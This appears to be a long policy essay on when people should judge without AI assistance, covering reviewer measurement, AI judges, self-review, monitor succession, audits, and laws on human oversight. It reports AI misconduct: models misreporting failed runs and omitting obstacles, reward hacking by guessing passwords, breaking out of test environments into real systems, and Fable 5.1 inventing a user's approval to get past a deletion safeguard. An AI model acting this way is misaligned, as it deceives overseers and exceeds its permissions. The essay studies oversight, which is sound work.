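An AI can still help to find a faulty requirement. In Browning and colleagues' audit, an AI found that seven published theorems were false as stated because each lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. But deciding how to fill such a gap is a separate task. When the mathematicians had found similar gaps themselves, they asked the papers' authors what they had meant. Similarly, an AI might notice that the VA's list doesn't match the law, but an official would then have to decide what the letters should contain.

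Someone entitled to decide can still be wrong, as Ghanem acknowledges. The decision may also not really be theirs. Li and colleagues would have the authorized person or institution set goals, with AI analyzing them and giving advice. But in Anthropic's trial with data analysts, the agent's preference strongly influenced choices between defensible options. An official with authority over a requirement should therefore write a first version without AI, then ask an AI to look for gaps. The case for unassisted work is stronger for writing requirements than for checking whether a formal statement matches its source, where the AI found errors that experts had missed.

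### Measuring reviewers without an answer key

An agency that relies on unassisted reviewers still needs some idea of how good they are, and each of the four ways to find out can mislead it.

One way to test reviewers is to plant cases with known errors and count how many they catch, but they may catch planted errors at a different rate from real ones. Ghanem reports that the finalists in a 2025 competition for automated security systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organizers had planted in software. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. Nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so we can't tell whether the planted ones were easier to find. People also can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of.

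Planted cases do help to interpret a review that finds nothing. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared AI-written formal statements with the textbooks they came from and saw no need to change any. The AI may have made no mistakes, or the expert may have missed them. The experts who worked with Browning had also approved their statements before the AI audit. A clean result means more if the auditor catches nearly all of a few dozen planted errors, and very little if they miss obvious ones.

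Waiting for outcomes avoids invented cases but misses errors that never come to light. Browning and colleagues report that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections by October 2026. That count doesn't show how many errors remain. The outcome may also be visible for only one of the possible decisions. A court learns whether the defendants it released came back for trial, but not whether those it detained would have. If the Home Office wrongly removes an asylum claimant, it may never hear what happened to them. Luck also affects how decisions turn out, so the agency needs many outcomes before it can judge a reviewer.

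Splitting a judgment into parts lets the agency test the parts that have clear answers. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents software that does this for mathematics papers. A fixed procedure determines whether Lean has a complete proof, and a language model judges whether the formal statement matches the paper. The model can mislabel the match, but it can't make an unproved result look proved. An asylum office could likewise check dates and places separately from the claimant's credibility.

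Splitting off the parts of a decision that can be checked usually leaves the hardest part. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes research in economics, the most common problems arose in matching formal statements to their sources, which no program could settle. An official who gets nearly every date right may still be a poor judge of credibility. The conclusion can also be wrong when every part is correct, if the split leaves out something important.

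The remaining option is to give the same cases to reviewers who can't see one another's answers. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with the same probability p on every case, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, if they do better than chance,

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

Zhang and colleagues' three human reviewers agreed in pairs on between 75.9% and 91.1% of cases. By this formula, they would have been right about 86% to 95% of the time. But this estimate is reliable only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Two officials who follow the same mistaken guidance will always agree, so the formula would put their accuracy at 100%.

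Low agreement is more informative. If each case has one right answer and two reviewers disagree on 24% of cases, at least one reviewer has an error rate of at least 12%, whether or not their errors are independent. But some disagreements come from an unclear standard. Zhang's reviewers disagreed about whether a translation was complete when it left out a property because Lean's own definitions already supplied it. Someone with authority over the specification would have to set a clearer standard for completeness.

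### When AI judges agree and are wrong

Agreement among AI models is even weaker evidence, because their mistakes overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one AI judge accepted 98.7% of the translations that the other accepted, and the researchers warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation. An agency that uses several AI judges therefore can't have a person review only the cases where the judges disagree and trust the rest.

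*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces a score for finding unreliable verdicts without an answer key. A panel of AI judges chooses between two answers, and the majority decides the verdict. The score rises when the panel's overall preference is close to even, or when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict. Where the data allow, it also rises when the judges' preferences shift after an irrelevant change, such as reversing the order of the answers. In one case, every judge chose the same answer, but the human evaluator preferred the other. The score flagged this case because the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the order.

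On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the panel was wrong 23.0% of the time overall but only 6.2% on the half of the questions with the lowest risk scores. The researchers also compared right and wrong verdicts for which the same judges had voted the same way, so the votes could not be used to tell them apart. The wrong verdict had the higher risk score in 69% of these comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance and 62% for the best of the simpler methods.

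This is a useful warning sign but far from a reliable one. In another test, limited to cases where the panel was confident, the score did little better than chance on one of the five sets of questions. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct judgment, particularly when the judges share a systematic error. Judges that have all learned the same falsehood may stick to it whatever the order of the answers.

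The researchers could test the score only because their questions came with answer keys or human preferences. An agency that used it on claims nobody can check would have to assume that unreliable verdicts show the same signs on those claims. It would still need people to review some low-scoring cases. A high score means only that the AI panel is unreliable on a case, and people may find that case just as hard.

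## Should decisions about AI systems get special treatment?

AI judges also grade other AI systems, and companies use those grades when deciding whether to release a model. Developers make related decisions when they grade a model's safety tests, change its training or the monitoring for bad behavior, let it do more without supervision, or accept a risk the tests revealed. Public agencies make similar decisions, such as whether to let software set VA disability ratings on its own.

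Three separate arguments support having people make decisions about AI systems without AI help. The assisting AI may be the system under review, or a closely related one, and so repeat its mistakes. It may also favor work that resembles its own. Finally, a wrong decision may weaken the checks that would have caught later mistakes.

### An AI that reviews itself

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests the company ran before the release. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal Slack channels and a near-final draft of the section on alignment (how far the model behaves as its developer intends). Its review described the draft as accurate but listed omissions, including two observations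 of worrying behavior that the draft covered only in aggregate, and gaps in the tests for some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and published its reasons for the omissions.

Mythos 5 had also reviewed the company's risk report in August. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Mythos 5 began it by stating its own conflict of interest.

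These reviews had some value because they showed readers what the company's staff had left out. But Mythos 5 was comparing a draft with the company's records. If the staff and the earlier Claude models had all overlooked a fault, it wouldn't be in the records, and the draft would still look accurate.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, general knowledge and programming questions with known right answers. When the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had got a math problem wrong and the other model had got it right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

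Yet on math problems that only one of the two models had solved, the same model was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. Both figures can be true because it was seldom the model that had gotten the problem wrong. A judge that always chose its own answer, and was right on 97 of 100 such problems, would score 97% and catch none of its own errors. A model's average accuracy as a judge is therefore a poor guide to how well it would review itself.

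This can happen without favoritism, since the models were judging anonymous answers. A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it the same way while checking an answer. In the earlier formula for assisted review, the share of errors the assisting AI misses would then be very high, and a reviewer who followed the AI would miss them too. However, the study used models that are now old, and it tested them on exam questions rather than safety tests. Chen and colleagues also found that the problem shrank when the judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

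An AI can also spoil a test while running it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's work. In a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless. A person who read only the write-up would probably believe the result, but one who opened a few of the raw runs behind it would find them empty.

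Newer models may not fix this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Claims about a model's abilities need the same caution, because developers use them to decide whether the model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a new training technique. The best agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had gained from a technique of their own.

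### Does an AI favor its own kind?

Favoritism could also bias an AI's verdict, even on work that it understands. The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024). All three models tested could tell their own writing from other texts more often than chance, and rated it above texts that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, their preference for it rose or fell in proportion. This suggests that the models favored the texts because they recognized them.

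Later researchers questioned the size of the effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early measures did not separate favoritism from quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Chen and colleagues removed that problem by using questions with known answers, but their 86% figure still does not separate favoritism from repeated misunderstanding.

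Anthropic asked Claude to grade records of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading output, and changed only the label that attributed each record to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the same records about 0.1 points more leniently, on a ten-point scale, when the label named Claude. Anthropic calls this bias clear but small, and says it is the first it has found since Claude Opus 4.7. It would change a verdict only in cases very close to the pass mark.

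The test measures only the label's effect. If Claude is lenient towards a familiar style of reasoning, it may be equally lenient under both labels, and the test would not detect it. In the grading experiment by Goel and colleagues, models gave higher marks to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, which suggests that this leniency occurs.

The preference also appears in realistic work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six recent models preferred their own output to better human work when Epoch AI tested them on its own tasks. This counts against letting an AI choose between its own safety plan and a person's. But a model may also prefer the worse piece because it can't tell good research from bad, in which case a different AI with equally poor judgment would do no better.

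Favoritism therefore seems real, but the one test that isolates the effect of the author's name found it to be tiny. The stronger reason to distrust self-review is that a model may repeat its own mistakes, which hiding the author's name does not prevent.

### When an error damages the next check

Suppose a developer uses an AI monitor to look for faults in its other systems. It replaces the monitor every month, and the current monitor helps check the new one. While the monitor works, a faulty replacement gets through 2% of the time. Once a monitor is faulty, its replacement is also faulty 90% of the time, because the developer trains the replacement partly on the old monitor's verdicts and the old monitor doesn't detect its own fault in the new one.

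Let F be the share of months in which the monitor is faulty. In the long run, monitors have to break as often as they recover, so

(1 − F) × 0.02 = F × 0.10

and F is one sixth, or about 17%. Now let a person review each replacement. Whenever they catch a faulty one, the developer installs a working monitor instead.

| Who reviews each replacement | Share of months with a faulty monitor |
|---|---|
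| Nobody | 16.7% |
| An assisted reviewer who catches 50% of faults while the current monitor works, and none once it is faulty | 9.1% |
| An unassisted reviewer who always catches 20% | 5.4% |
| An unassisted reviewer who always catches 50% | 1.8% |

In an ordinary series of decisions with a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the rate to 1%. Here the same reviewer cuts the number of faulty months by a factor of nine, because each catch also prevents the faults that would have followed. Even the unassisted reviewer who catches only 20% does better than the assisted one. A developer that compared those two reviewers while its monitor was working would see the unassisted one catch 20% of errors and the assisted one 50%, and would wrongly choose the assisted one.

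Ordinary high stakes raise L, the harm from one missed error, but they don't make the next error more likely to get through.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how often a fault passes from one monitor to the next. If a faulty monitor's replacement were faulty only 20% of the time, the share without any review would be 2.4%, hardly more than for unrelated decisions. The argument therefore applies only to decisions about systems that will help approve their own successors, or that shape those systems. Most decisions about AI don't involve such systems. If the VA buys a tool that summarizes blood pressure readings badly, the harm may be serious, but the tool won't help choose its replacement.

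A weak check let faults through during the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated computer tasks and rewards success. Some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, so they rewarded the model for guessing common ones such as "admin123" or for creating new access keys. The company had tested the tasks by having older models look for such loopholes, but those models weren't capable enough to find them all. It also hadn't retested old tasks after improving its procedure. A fuller audit found that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded this kind of cheating or left room for it.

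Anthropic credits the discovery to manual review early in the training run. That supports having somebody read raw training records, though it doesn't show that only a person could have found the problem. The company has since found that older models catch more of the loopholes when given more computing time and better instructions.

### How developers divide the work

For each new model, Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated investigations in which other AI models probe its behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 screens training records for cheating. A Claude-based investigator looks for places where the new model's internal workings differ from what the model wrote. Claude then sorts the findings into groups, and people review the groups. This is an assisted review, since Claude has chosen and arranged what the people see. Experts also read hundreds of the tens of thousands of test records themselves.

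People may even rely on AI judgments to decide how far to trust other AI judgments. The next system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports how often the model treated a test as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator examines each record and a judge scores it. 43% of the records scored 6 or higher out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If the judge scores these records wrongly, readers will misjudge how far to trust the other tests.

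Google DeepMind also plans to use AI for oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that they will not rely purely on people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems, because it is difficult to supervise a system more capable than oneself. They do recommend separating the team that attacks a model's safeguards from the team that builds them, to reduce shared blind spots. The attackers can be internal experts or an outside partner.

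Outsiders have found things that developers missed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then searched its old test records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that its alignment tests had not caught these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces plans for an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

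METR's earlier work shows that reviews called "independent" can differ widely. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

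Another review in November drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic could make redactions, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made them. Access to internal data matters more to a review's value than whether the reviewer works outside the company, because an outsider who sees only the developer's summary has the same problem as an asylum official who reads only the AI's summary.

Even an outsider with full access can share the developer's blind spots. Ghanem points out that under IEEE 1012, a long-standing engineering standard for independent checking, the test is whether the checker is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organizations can meet all three conditions while using the same AI model. An auditor that reads Anthropic's test records with Claude's help would be formally independent but would tend to miss the same faults as Anthropic's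 own staff.

### Keeping the category small

Almost any decision at an AI company now involves AI. Benzinga (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, says Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that the company adds to its products and systems. If every change to an AI system required unassisted review, Anthropic would have to stop using Claude for most of its engineering, and reviewers would rush and catch fewer problems.

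The example of the monitor suggests that a change should get special treatment if it affects a check that will help to approve later systems, or the standard that those systems have to meet. A change to the program that grades safety tests qualifies, but a change to the color of a button doesn't, whether a person or Claude wrote it. Some innocent-looking changes will alter a check by accident, so a developer would need automatic tests that detect when a grader's verdicts have shifted.

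Test records are harder to review because there are too many for anyone to read them all. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 records would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Reading a random sample of 300 would take a feasible 75 hours, but would reliably catch only the more common faults. The sample has a 95% chance of including a fault that appears in 1% of records, but only a 3% chance if the fault appears in one record in 10,000. In Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, its monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases, so a random sample of this size would probably have missed it.

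A sample is better for checking the AI grader. If people grade 300 random records without seeing the AI's grades, then compare the two sets of grades, they can learn how often the grader errs on common kinds of behavior. For rare kinds, the developer has to rely on planted faults and AI searches, preferably by more than one kind of model.

People also have to check the AI system's work itself, rather than rely on the system's account of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the new model on tests that offer a chance to cheat, then skimmed the cases that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to have bugs, judging by the model's account of its work. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and that the grader was right. This is one tentative case, but it shows a person doing worse than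 the software because they relied on the model's account.

Removing the AI from a staff review doesn't make the review impartial, because staff have interests too. They may want to release a model on time, and many own shares in the company. Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions more than once. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

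These disputes are often about what the threshold means. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a regular critic of such assessments, calls the risk decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. He disputes the decision on automated research and wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the one for automated research since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for that, but whoever changes a threshold can change the verdict without altering any test result. An unassisted employee is a weak safeguard against this, and a better one is an outsider who can see the raw evidence and publish a disagreement.

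The strongest objection to the case for unassisted human review is that an AI from another developer might do the job. In the monitor example, the reviewer has to catch faults even when the current monitor is broken, but the arithmetic doesn't require the reviewer to be human. A model that shares no training with the monitor could do it, perhaps with a higher catch rate.

Ghanem lists six things that two systems may share: training data, the model they descend from, training methods, surrounding tools, checking method, and the standard they check against. Switching to another vendor changes the training methods and usually part of the ancestry. Much of the training data will still be the same public text, which may be one reason models from different developers fail together so often. Conventional rule-based programs share far less with the model, but each covers only the faults it was written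 to find.

So a developer that wants to find more faults in a grader or monitor should first try another company's model or a fixed program. People are still needed to produce the reference answers that show whether that model or program works, because answers from an AI would themselves need checking. Someone with the authority to do so still has to choose the standard and decide what risk to accept. Ghanem likewise reserves a few decisions for people, however capable the AI becomes.

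### What is left for unassisted people

The objections remove most of the original category. The table shows what remains of each decision.

| Decision | What a person does without AI | What can remain assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Writes the standard for passing, before the results arrive | Running the tests and comparing the results with the standard |
| Grading safety tests | Grades a random sample from the raw records | Grading the rest and searching for rare faults |
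| Changing training or monitoring | Supplies the reference verdicts for testing any new grader or monitor | All other changes |
| Widening what an AI may do alone | Decides on any power over its own checks or permissions | Permission for ordinary tasks |
| Accepting a known risk | Writes down why the risk is acceptable and what would change that, for an outsider to examine | Estimating how large the risk is |

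None of these tasks requires a person to review a whole model unaided, and most come up only a few times per release. A person can use AI afterwards to look for gaps in a standard or a list of reasons, as the mathematicians did with their formal statements. The release decision can be based mostly on AI-assisted work if the standard, the sample grades and the reference verdicts are sound.

A public agency such as the VA needs even less, because it doesn't train its own models. It does choose the test cases it uses to decide whether to accept a tool. Officials can give every later test of the tool a sound basis by working out the right answers to those cases from the original files, without the vendor's software. If they instead start from the tool's own output and correct only what looks wrong, any errors they miss will count as correct in later tests.

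The person also has to record the decision somewhere the AI can't write to. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 set out to delete a computing job to free capacity for an experiment, and a safeguard required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation of the user giving approval, but Anthropic found that the user had never written it.

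## Which decisions do existing rules reserve for people, and on what grounds?

The safeguard that Fable 5.1 responded to with an invented quotation required a user's approval, but the user could have asked another model for advice before approving the deletion. Most laws and official policies on human oversight similarly give a person the final say, or occasionally require two people to check. Few require anyone to judge without AI, and those that do mostly have reasons other than accuracy.

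### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, notes that these include systems public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. A tool that proposed disability ratings would probably count as high-risk if a European agency used it.

The EU AI Act's oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. The rule aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so its main ground is that the system may make errors. It protects an official's power to disagree with the AI, but officials can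 comply with it even if they always see the AI's answer first.

Under the article, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since wrong recommendations misled even AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Recital 73*, a passage of the preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, bases this requirement on the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

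Both people's reviews are still assisted, because each starts from the match the system proposed. Suppose each would confirm 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, 16% of false matches would get past both, but if the same lookalikes fooled them both, 40% would. A system's false matches are often lookalikes, so the true figure is probably well above 16%. An agency could make the checks more independent by showing each person several similar faces without revealing which one the system chose. The Act doesn't require this, and one of the two people may be the system's operator.

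The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification and benefits eligibility, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into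 regulated products. The Commission's updated text shows no change to Article 14.

### Nuclear weapons

According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five states that the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out.

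A person in the loop may still depend heavily on AI. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed limits on how AI tools may assist in nuclear operations. Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, protects the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, but it also supports the use of AI in early warning networks and planning. A president could therefore give the order personally after an AI had detected the apparent attack and helped to draft the options.

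The stated grounds are mostly responsibility and authority. China wants human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility", and Russia regards the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. A bill by the US senator Elissa Slotkin would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the decision belongs solely to the commander in chief, and that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of using AI. On that view, the ban should stand even if an AI were proven to make better launch decisions.

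### Courts

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court went further than requiring a human final say. It told the state's district judges not to use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment because, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, responsibility for a judgment lies fully with the judge. To keep case information confidential, the court also told judges to avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT unless it or the Supreme Court had approved them.

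Kerala's judges may still use approved tools for translation and legal databases, if they verify the results. It is less clear whether a judge who reads an AI's summary of the testimony has used AI to "arrive at" a finding. The Gujarat High Court's 2026 policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, explicitly bars AI from summarizing testimony, as well as from sorting evidence, filtering it for relevance or assessing credibility. It also bars AI-written judgments, even if a judge reviews them. The court gives many grounds, including accountability, public confidence, confidentiality, the right to a fair hearing, and the risk of bias and invented cases.

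This comes close to requiring unassisted judgment on evidence, but not in the rest of the judge's work. The court allows AI to find precedents, extract the principle behind a ruling and outline a judgment, as long as the judge reviews and rewrites the outline. Allowing AI outlines fits poorly with the ban on using AI to prepare judgments, because an outline can determine which issues the judge considers.

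Other courts have set or proposed different limits on AI. One Indian chief justice directed that judicial officers not use it for legal research either, News Arena India reports. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations of June 2026 would forbid reaching an outcome through an algorithm "alone", though they would also bar AI from determining a witness's credibility.

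In England and Wales, AI may "support but not replace" judicial decisions, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* that the judiciary has tested AI for summarizing material and building chronologies. But the judiciary's guidance warns against using AI for legal research, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*.

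That is nearly the reverse of Gujarat's rule, although both judiciaries give accountability and public confidence as grounds. Those grounds evidently don't determine which tasks an AI may do. Gujarat's choice makes more sense for catching errors, because a judge can spot a false citation more easily than an omission from a summary.

### Peer review

Two of the clearest bans come from science. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, banned its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyze grant applications or write critiques (*The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). The reason was confidentiality, and AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023) quotes NIH's explanation that AI tools offer no guarantee of where data will go or who will see it. The US National Science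 Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) raised the same concern about outside AI services.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted two policies for reviewing in 2026. Policy A bans language models entirely. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points or outline the review. Reviewers who give a paper to a model must choose one that limits how long it keeps the data and doesn't train on the paper. The organizers adopted two policies because researchers disagree, with some seeing AI as a way to improve peer review and others as a grave danger to academia (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). This reason concerns legitimacy, since authors are more likely to accept a verdict if they accept how the reviewer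 reached it. ICLR, a similar conference, instead requires people to declare any use of a language model, and its organizers based this 2026 policy on their existing code of ethics.

| Rule | What it demands of people | AI help it leaves open | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Power to override | Any | Error |
| EU, remote biometric identification | Two separate checks | The proposed match | Error |
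| Nuclear commitments | Control of the decision | Warning and planning | Responsibility, authority |
| Courts in England and Wales | The judge's own decision | Summaries, chronologies | Accountability, public confidence |
| Kerala courts | Findings and orders without AI | Translation, legal databases | Accountability |
| Gujarat courts | Evidence and decision without AI | Legal research, outlines | Accountability, fair hearing, error and others |
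| ICML Policy B | The reviewer's own assessment | Explaining the paper, polishing | Legitimacy |
| ICML Policy A | The whole review without AI | None from language models | Legitimacy |
| NIH | Analysis and critique without generative AI | None for those tasks | Confidentiality |

Only the last two rule out AI help with the whole judgment, and neither does so because people judge better alone.

### Why a more accurate AI would not settle it

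The risk of error justifies keeping a person involved only if that person catches mistakes that would otherwise get through. The other grounds would still apply even if the AI were more accurate.

Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision and face the consequences of making it badly. Nobody can discipline an AI for its mistakes, even if it makes half as many as a judge. But a judge can be accountable for work done with help. The Gujarat court evidently agrees, since its policy makes anyone who signs an AI's output liable for the errors in it.

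Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide. Presidents have advisers who know more about missiles than they do, but nobody elected those advisers. A very good AI could likewise advise a president without gaining any right to order a launch.

Confidentiality differs from the other grounds because it is a reason to exclude a tool rather than to prefer a human decision. A more accurate review does little for a scientist whose unpublished idea has leaked. The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* allows that AI may have "great promise" and still rejects it on this ground. A secure tool would remove the objection, so NIH would need a different reason for its ban if it ran a secure model of its own. ICML's conditions for Policy B are one attempt to keep submissions confidential, and the English judiciary approves only tools that store data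 in Britain and have no access to the web.

The right to be heard entitles people to put their case to someone who can change the outcome, and to get reasons. Nowak proposes that aid agencies let software build a queue of households for human review but never reject anyone, so that "a human one can ask 'why?'" makes the final decision. The reviewing official sees the software's ranking, so this is assisted review. If the money runs out before the official reaches the end of the queue, the remaining households are in practice rejected because of their ranking.

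An AI might also listen to people and give reasons, perhaps more patiently than an overworked official. Defenders of a human hearing then have to rely on accountability, or argue that being judged by another person matters in itself. Still, the right to a hearing is the ground that comes closest to requiring unassisted work. An asylum claimant who has described being tortured has not had a proper hearing if the official read only a summary that omitted the torture. The official has to read or hear the claimant's own words, though an AI could still help find the relevant law.

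Giving a person the final say reduces accuracy when the AI is more accurate, and barring that person from using AI may reduce it further. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion scored five to eight points below the AI alone, and clinicians without it scored another seven to ten points lower. If those gaps held for real decisions, the first would be the loss from giving a person the final say, and the second would be the added loss from banning AI help. Someone who wants a doctor to be responsible has good reason to accept the first loss, but needs a further argument for accepting the second.

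### When the person only signs

The further argument is that a person can have the final say without really deciding anything. Suppose a judge skims an AI's proposed ruling, finds it plausible and signs it. The judge is liable for the ruling but can defend it only by repeating the AI's reasons. Power has passed to the model and the company that trained it, though nobody appointed either to the bench. The parties have presented their case, but the judge has considered only the AI's version of it. If the tool was insecure, signing the ruling doesn't make the case file private again. So a person who decides in name only satisfies none of the four grounds, however clearly the law gives them authority.

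The forum post *AI's latest casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to the person responsible for it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a news report that several of the contractors OpenAI had hired to grade its models' answers had used AI to do the work.

It is unclear how often officials merely sign what software proposes. The analysts in Anthropic's trial usually sided with the agent, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found modest effects in court decisions, which suggests that judges haven't simply adopted the software's proposals.

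The argument is a serious problem for rules that require only a signature or a power to override, but it doesn't show that people must work without any AI. A judge who uses software to find precedents has still made the decision if she has read the testimony, can defend the ruling from the record, and would have ruled differently on different evidence. The danger is greatest when the AI supplies the conclusion or the only account of the facts. Gujarat's rule on evidence and ICML's Policy B both restrict that kind of help while allowing other kinds. A benefits agency could similarly let an AI search a veteran's record but require the official to write down a rating, with reasons, before seeing the AI's rating.

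Banning AI also does not guarantee that a person judges each request. The Los Angeles court's staff worked without AI and still granted every default judgment request in the sample, including the defective ones. They may have considered the defendants' side no more than a clerk who signs whatever an AI proposes.

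## Where is unassisted review too weak to be worth keeping?

The Los Angeles court staff saw no AI output and could reject requests, yet they let through every defective request in the sample. An organization with a review like that has to decide whether to keep it. Even if an AI is more accurate on average, that doesn't settle the question, because people may still do better on some cases.

### When the AI is more accurate on average

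Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind show how this can happen. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict was treated as the right answer. The researchers also built an AI checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The AI checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers used its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

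Next, 475 online workers checked the same sentences without the AI. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single worker and 80.6% for the majority vote of the five or six workers who checked each sentence.

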